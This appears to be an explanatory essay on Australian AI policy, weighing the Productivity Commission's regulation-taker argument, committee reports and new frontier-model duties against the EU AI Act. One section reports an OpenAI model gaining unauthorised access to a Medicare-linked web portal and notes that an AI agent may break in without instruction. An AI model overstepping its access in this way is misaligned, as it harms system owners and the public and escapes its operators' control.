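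Direct evidence about the AI Act would be better than any analogy. But the high-risk duties have been postponed, so nobody can yet measure their effects, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026.

Four months of enforcement is a short time to study. The same three economists' earliest GDPR estimate, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), also relied on about four months of data after the law took effect. It put the fall in weekly deals at 17.6%, well below the 26.1% fall in monthly deals that they reported in 2021 using a longer period. The estimates also differ in method, but the gap between them is a good reason to be cautious about early figures for the AI Act.

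Researchers can already look for signs that companies changed their plans because they expected the Act, as app developers may have done before the GDPR. The usual comparison with the United States will be difficult because the US attracts far more AI investment than any other country, for reasons that go well beyond regulation. The EU also postponed the high-risk duties, which changed what companies were expecting. Comparing European firms that make high-risk systems with those that make minimal-risk ones would avoid some of these problems.

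## The case for aligning with the EU, and what Australia decided

The Productivity Commission advised against an EU-style AI law but gave a good reason for Australia to keep its rules close to the EU's. Australia is likely to import much of its AI, and its own developers often want to sell abroad, so larger markets influence what kind of AI Australians use.

### Why a small market might follow larger ones

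In 2024 the Productivity Commission wrote that Australia was likely to be a regulation taker "to some extent". An imported AI model complies with the rules of the country it comes from. An Australian developer who wants European customers has to follow European rules, whatever the Australian government decides.

The Commission thought developers might not sell in Australia if its rules on AI design were stricter than those of larger markets, or just different. Looser rules might change little, because developers would still build their products to satisfy the EU or the United States. The Commission concluded that Australia should set its own mandatory standards only where developers can easily meet them, or where keeping a product out would do more good than harm, as in a safety recall.

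This argument is persuasive for rules about how companies build a model, since few would train a separate one for a market of Australia's size. It is weaker for rules about how people use AI. The EU can require a European employer to have a person oversee its recruitment software, but that requirement doesn't apply to an employer in Perth. A supplier can also leave out a warning or safeguard in countries that don't require it. Looser Australian rules could therefore make a real difference to Australians, even if the underlying model is the same everywhere.

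The argument is also much stronger against an unusual law than against an EU-style one. If Australia matched the EU's rules exactly, a supplier that already sold in Europe would have little extra to do, and most of the new cost would fall on firms that sell only in Australia. The Commission needed its other evidence, on the cost of the GDPR and on duplication, to argue against a law like the EU's.

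### Accepting EU standards without copying the EU's law

The Commission's 2024 paper suggests that Australia could get some of the benefits of alignment by recognising overseas standards, which the Commission said would not need new regulation. For example, Australia could treat an AI tool that satisfied EU standards as meeting the relevant Australian standards too. Australian businesses would then save the cost of retesting, whether they were importing a foreign product or exporting their own.

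Recognising EU standards would leave Australian firms more choice than copying the Act. If Australia recognised the standards, a Melbourne firm with no European customers could ignore them and meet Australia's own standards in some other way. A copied Act would bind that firm, and Australia would have to create the bans, the duties and a regulator to enforce them. Australia could also recognise American or Japanese standards alongside European ones, but it could hardly copy several countries' laws at once.

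Recognising compliance with the EU's rules only helps where Australia has a standard of its own to meet. It has one for medical devices, but recruitment software needs no approval before sale, so its suppliers would gain nothing from proving that they met the EU's rules. The EU has also postponed most of its high-risk duties until December 2027, so Australia would have little compliance to recognise before then.

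In 2025 the Productivity Commission put less emphasis on alignment with the EU. In August it treated consistency with other countries as a reason to hold back on AI regulation, because it thought few had AI laws. By December it doubted that consistency was possible without a consensus. Neither of the two AI recommendations in its final report mentions recognising foreign standards.

A lack of consensus is a good reason not to copy any one country, but not a good reason to drop recognition, which would let Australia accept the standards of several markets without choosing between them.

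### Those who wanted an Australian AI law

Several of the most prominent calls for stronger regulation were for an Australian law rather than the EU's. The Senate's Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, set up in March 2024, published its final report that November, two months after the government proposed the mandatory guardrails. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, the main recommendation was a dedicated law for high-risk uses of AI across the economy. The law would list high-risk uses, including general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and the government could add to the list.

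The committee's proposal, like the EU's Act, covered the whole economy and concentrated on high-risk uses. But it classed all general-purpose models as high-risk, which the EU does not do. The EU gives these models their own duties. A company that had organised its compliance around the EU's categories would have found its general-purpose model classified differently in Australia, the kind of local variation the Commission had warned about in January. The committee could have made its law easier for foreign suppliers by following the EU more closely.

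The Commission responded to proposals of this kind by recommending that AI-specific regulation be a last resort. Its criticism of how the guardrails treated general-purpose models also applies to the committee's list.

Two senators from the Coalition, the conservative alliance then in opposition, also disagreed with the majority. In their *Dissenting report*, McGrath and Reynolds called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges. They wanted any framework to protect cyber security, intellectual property, national security and democratic institutions without limiting the opportunities AI offers, including new jobs. The Commission similarly weighed benefits against harms, but the senators gave more prominence to security.

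The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, wanted a "third way" for Australia and objected to its being merely a regulation taker. But in 2024 the Commission had urged the government to be active in international forums, and it hoped that other countries might eventually copy successful Australian rules, especially technology-neutral ones.

Both sides thought Australia could have some influence, but they disagreed about how to get it. A well-designed Australian AI law would give other governments something to study, but foreign developers could avoid it by staying out of the Australian market. The Commission's approach carries less risk of that, but other countries are unlikely to copy Australia's reliance on existing laws until Australia has finished its gap analyses and can show that those laws work.

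### Opaque systems and workplace consultation

ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, argued that existing law is hard to apply to opaque AI systems. Someone who suspects that software rejected their job application because of their race may be unable to find out what the software did, and without that information they can do little to enforce their right not to suffer discrimination. The EU requires providers of high-risk systems to keep logs and technical documents, which should make such a claim easier to investigate.

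The Productivity Commission answered that opacity is not a problem for every law. That is true, because an inspector can enforce a limit on truck drivers' hours without understanding any software. But in a 2024 paper the Commission had listed anti-discrimination law among the existing laws most relevant to AI, and this is one of the areas where opacity matters most. In the same paper, it conceded that the nature of AI may "challenge or prevent effective enforcement".

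The Commission also gave part of a better answer in its 2024 paper, where it suggested that a technology-neutral rule could target opaque decision-making, whatever software was involved. Australia could require organisations to keep records of important automated decisions and explain them on request, much as Colorado will from 2027. This would address much of ADM+S's objection without an AI-specific law, but the Commission did not include such a rule in its 2025 recommendations on AI.

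The unions' complaint was mainly about consultation. Australia's Fair Work Act requires enterprise agreements, which set pay and conditions at particular workplaces, to make employers consult staff about major changes likely to affect them significantly. Industry-wide awards contain similar clauses. The Australian Council of Trade Unions and the United Workers Union told the Commission that the Act's requirement was not enough for AI, and employer groups said it was. The Productivity Commission set out both views without deciding between them.

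The unions' concern is reasonable, because software for monitoring staff can arrive through a series of small updates, none of which looks like a major change. But Parliament could deal with this by amending the Fair Work Act, and under its own method the Commission would recommend doing so if a gap analysis confirmed the problem. The Finance Sector Union wanted to go further, and supported the Senate committee's call for a dedicated law on high-risk AI, according to FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations*.

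### From the National AI Plan to standards for data centres

The Australian Government's National AI Plan of December 2025 was close to the Commission's position and relied mainly on existing law. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, commits ministers to updating the law as harms emerge and introducing "targeted laws where needed". This restricts new laws slightly less than the Commission's position does, because a minister can decide that a new law is needed without first showing that a technology-neutral one would be inadequate.

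The Australian Government (2026) took about 16 months to answer the Senate committee, tabling its response on 1 April 2026. It compared AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and organised the response around the National AI Plan's aims of capturing the opportunity, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. By then it had dropped the guardrails, the proposal closest to what the committee wanted.

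In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would have mandatory AI standards. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called this a significant change of policy. The first version of the standards was mostly about infrastructure. According to the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, large data centres will be legally required to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. They will also have to cut their power use when the grid needs it and use water as efficiently as possible. A new Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department will coordinate the work, and the government expects to legislate in early 2027.

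These standards have little in common with the EU's Act, which mainly regulates how AI products affect people. The regulation-taker argument also applies differently to data centres, because a company that dislikes Australia's rules can build in another country and still sell its chatbot to Australians. Australia would therefore risk losing investment rather than access to AI.

Albanese also promised that no company should train AI on Australian creative works without the artist's control. The government moved faster on this than the Productivity Commission had advised. In its final report, the Commission called changes to copyright law premature and recommended monitoring the market for three years before deciding whether to hold a review.

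A week after Albanese's speech, a group of ministers published a list of AI safety priorities. It included a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to design safe products, changes to privacy law, and possible changes to consumer law. Fraser (2026), writing for ADM+S, noted that the list also covered the government's own use of automated decision-making. Most of this follows the Commission's method, since ministers would amend laws field by field. The digital duty of care is the most ambitious item, but it would apply to digital services generally as well as to AI.

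The ADM+S Centre called the data centre standards and the Office of AI "a good starting point". It wanted the government to do much more about other risks, including deceptive deepfakes and health apps that give unsafe results.

### The OpenAI breach

The government's position changed again after a security incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a web portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The incident did not become public until September, when the government commissioned a rapid review of how Australia deals with AI cyber breaches.

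Parliament was already running its own inquiry through a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which both Houses had agreed on 20 August to establish (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). The committee sent the Prime Minister early advice in a letter on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted Australia's security agencies to get early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia.

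That condition would give Australia leverage over companies that want to use its land and electricity, but not over those that train their models elsewhere and sell to Australians online. The committee's letter also caused a political argument. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported one senator's concern about interference and an accusation that the government had vetted the letter.

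On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator and a set of binding duties for "frontier" AI companies, meaning those that develop the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) and White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, list the main requirements. A company would have to:

- allow independent evaluation of its models
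- assess the risks they pose
- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- quickly notify the government of incidents
- keep disclosing its safety and security framework.

The regulator could impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had not set a date for introducing this legislation, though it had set one for the data centre standards.

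These duties are much narrower than the guardrails because they apply only to developers of the most advanced models. A bank or employer that used AI to make high-risk decisions would have no new obligations under them. For the developers, though, the plan is similar to one part of the EU's Act, which already requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risks to evaluate those models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

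The government has therefore proposed something like the EU's rules for powerful models, but not its rules for high-risk uses. This overlap would make the Commission's 2024 idea of recognition more useful than it was then, because Australia could accept the results of model evaluations already done for the EU. Australia would still need its own incident reports, because its government has to know quickly when a model has broken into an Australian system.

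The overlap also makes companies less likely to leave Australia over the new rules. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the joint committee in October that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents. One company's support for one of the duties is limited evidence, but developers seem able to meet at least that duty easily, as the Commission wanted.

It is harder to say whether the plan passes the Commission's last-resort test. Unauthorised access to a computer is already a crime in Australia, so in one sense existing law covers the harm. But such offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and an AI agent may break into a system without being told to. Parliament could try to close that gap with a technology-neutral duty on whoever operates the software. Such a duty might lead to compensation or punishment after a breach, but it would not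 give Australia early warning about a dangerous model. The case for AI-specific rules is stronger here than for most of the uses the guardrails would have covered.

### The joint committee's final report

The joint committee published its final report later in November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee wants Australia neither to simply follow the bigger AI powers nor to stay on the sidelines. That is closer to the Human Technology Institute's view than to the idea of Australia as a regulation taker. The article doesn't mention the EU's Act or the Productivity Commission, and it describes no recommendation for an EU-style law covering high-risk uses across the economy.

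The committee supported an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already announced, and wanted a new parliamentary committee to monitor AI as it develops. After hearing that workers often feel management imposes AI on them, it also recommended that the government encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI tools. This partly meets the unions' position, but they had argued for a stronger legal right to consultation.

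The committee shared the Commission's interest in productivity and recommended helping small businesses in particular to benefit from AI. Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee supported investment in data centres and the training of advanced models in Australia. The committee also wanted to reserve some computing capacity for domestic use and place conditions on companies that train advanced models there.

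The committee disagreed most clearly with the Commission over copyright. It recommended a mechanism to help creators get paid when companies train AI on their work, with penalties for companies that do not comply, whereas the Commission had wanted to wait three years. The government has not yet turned any of the committee's recommendations into law.
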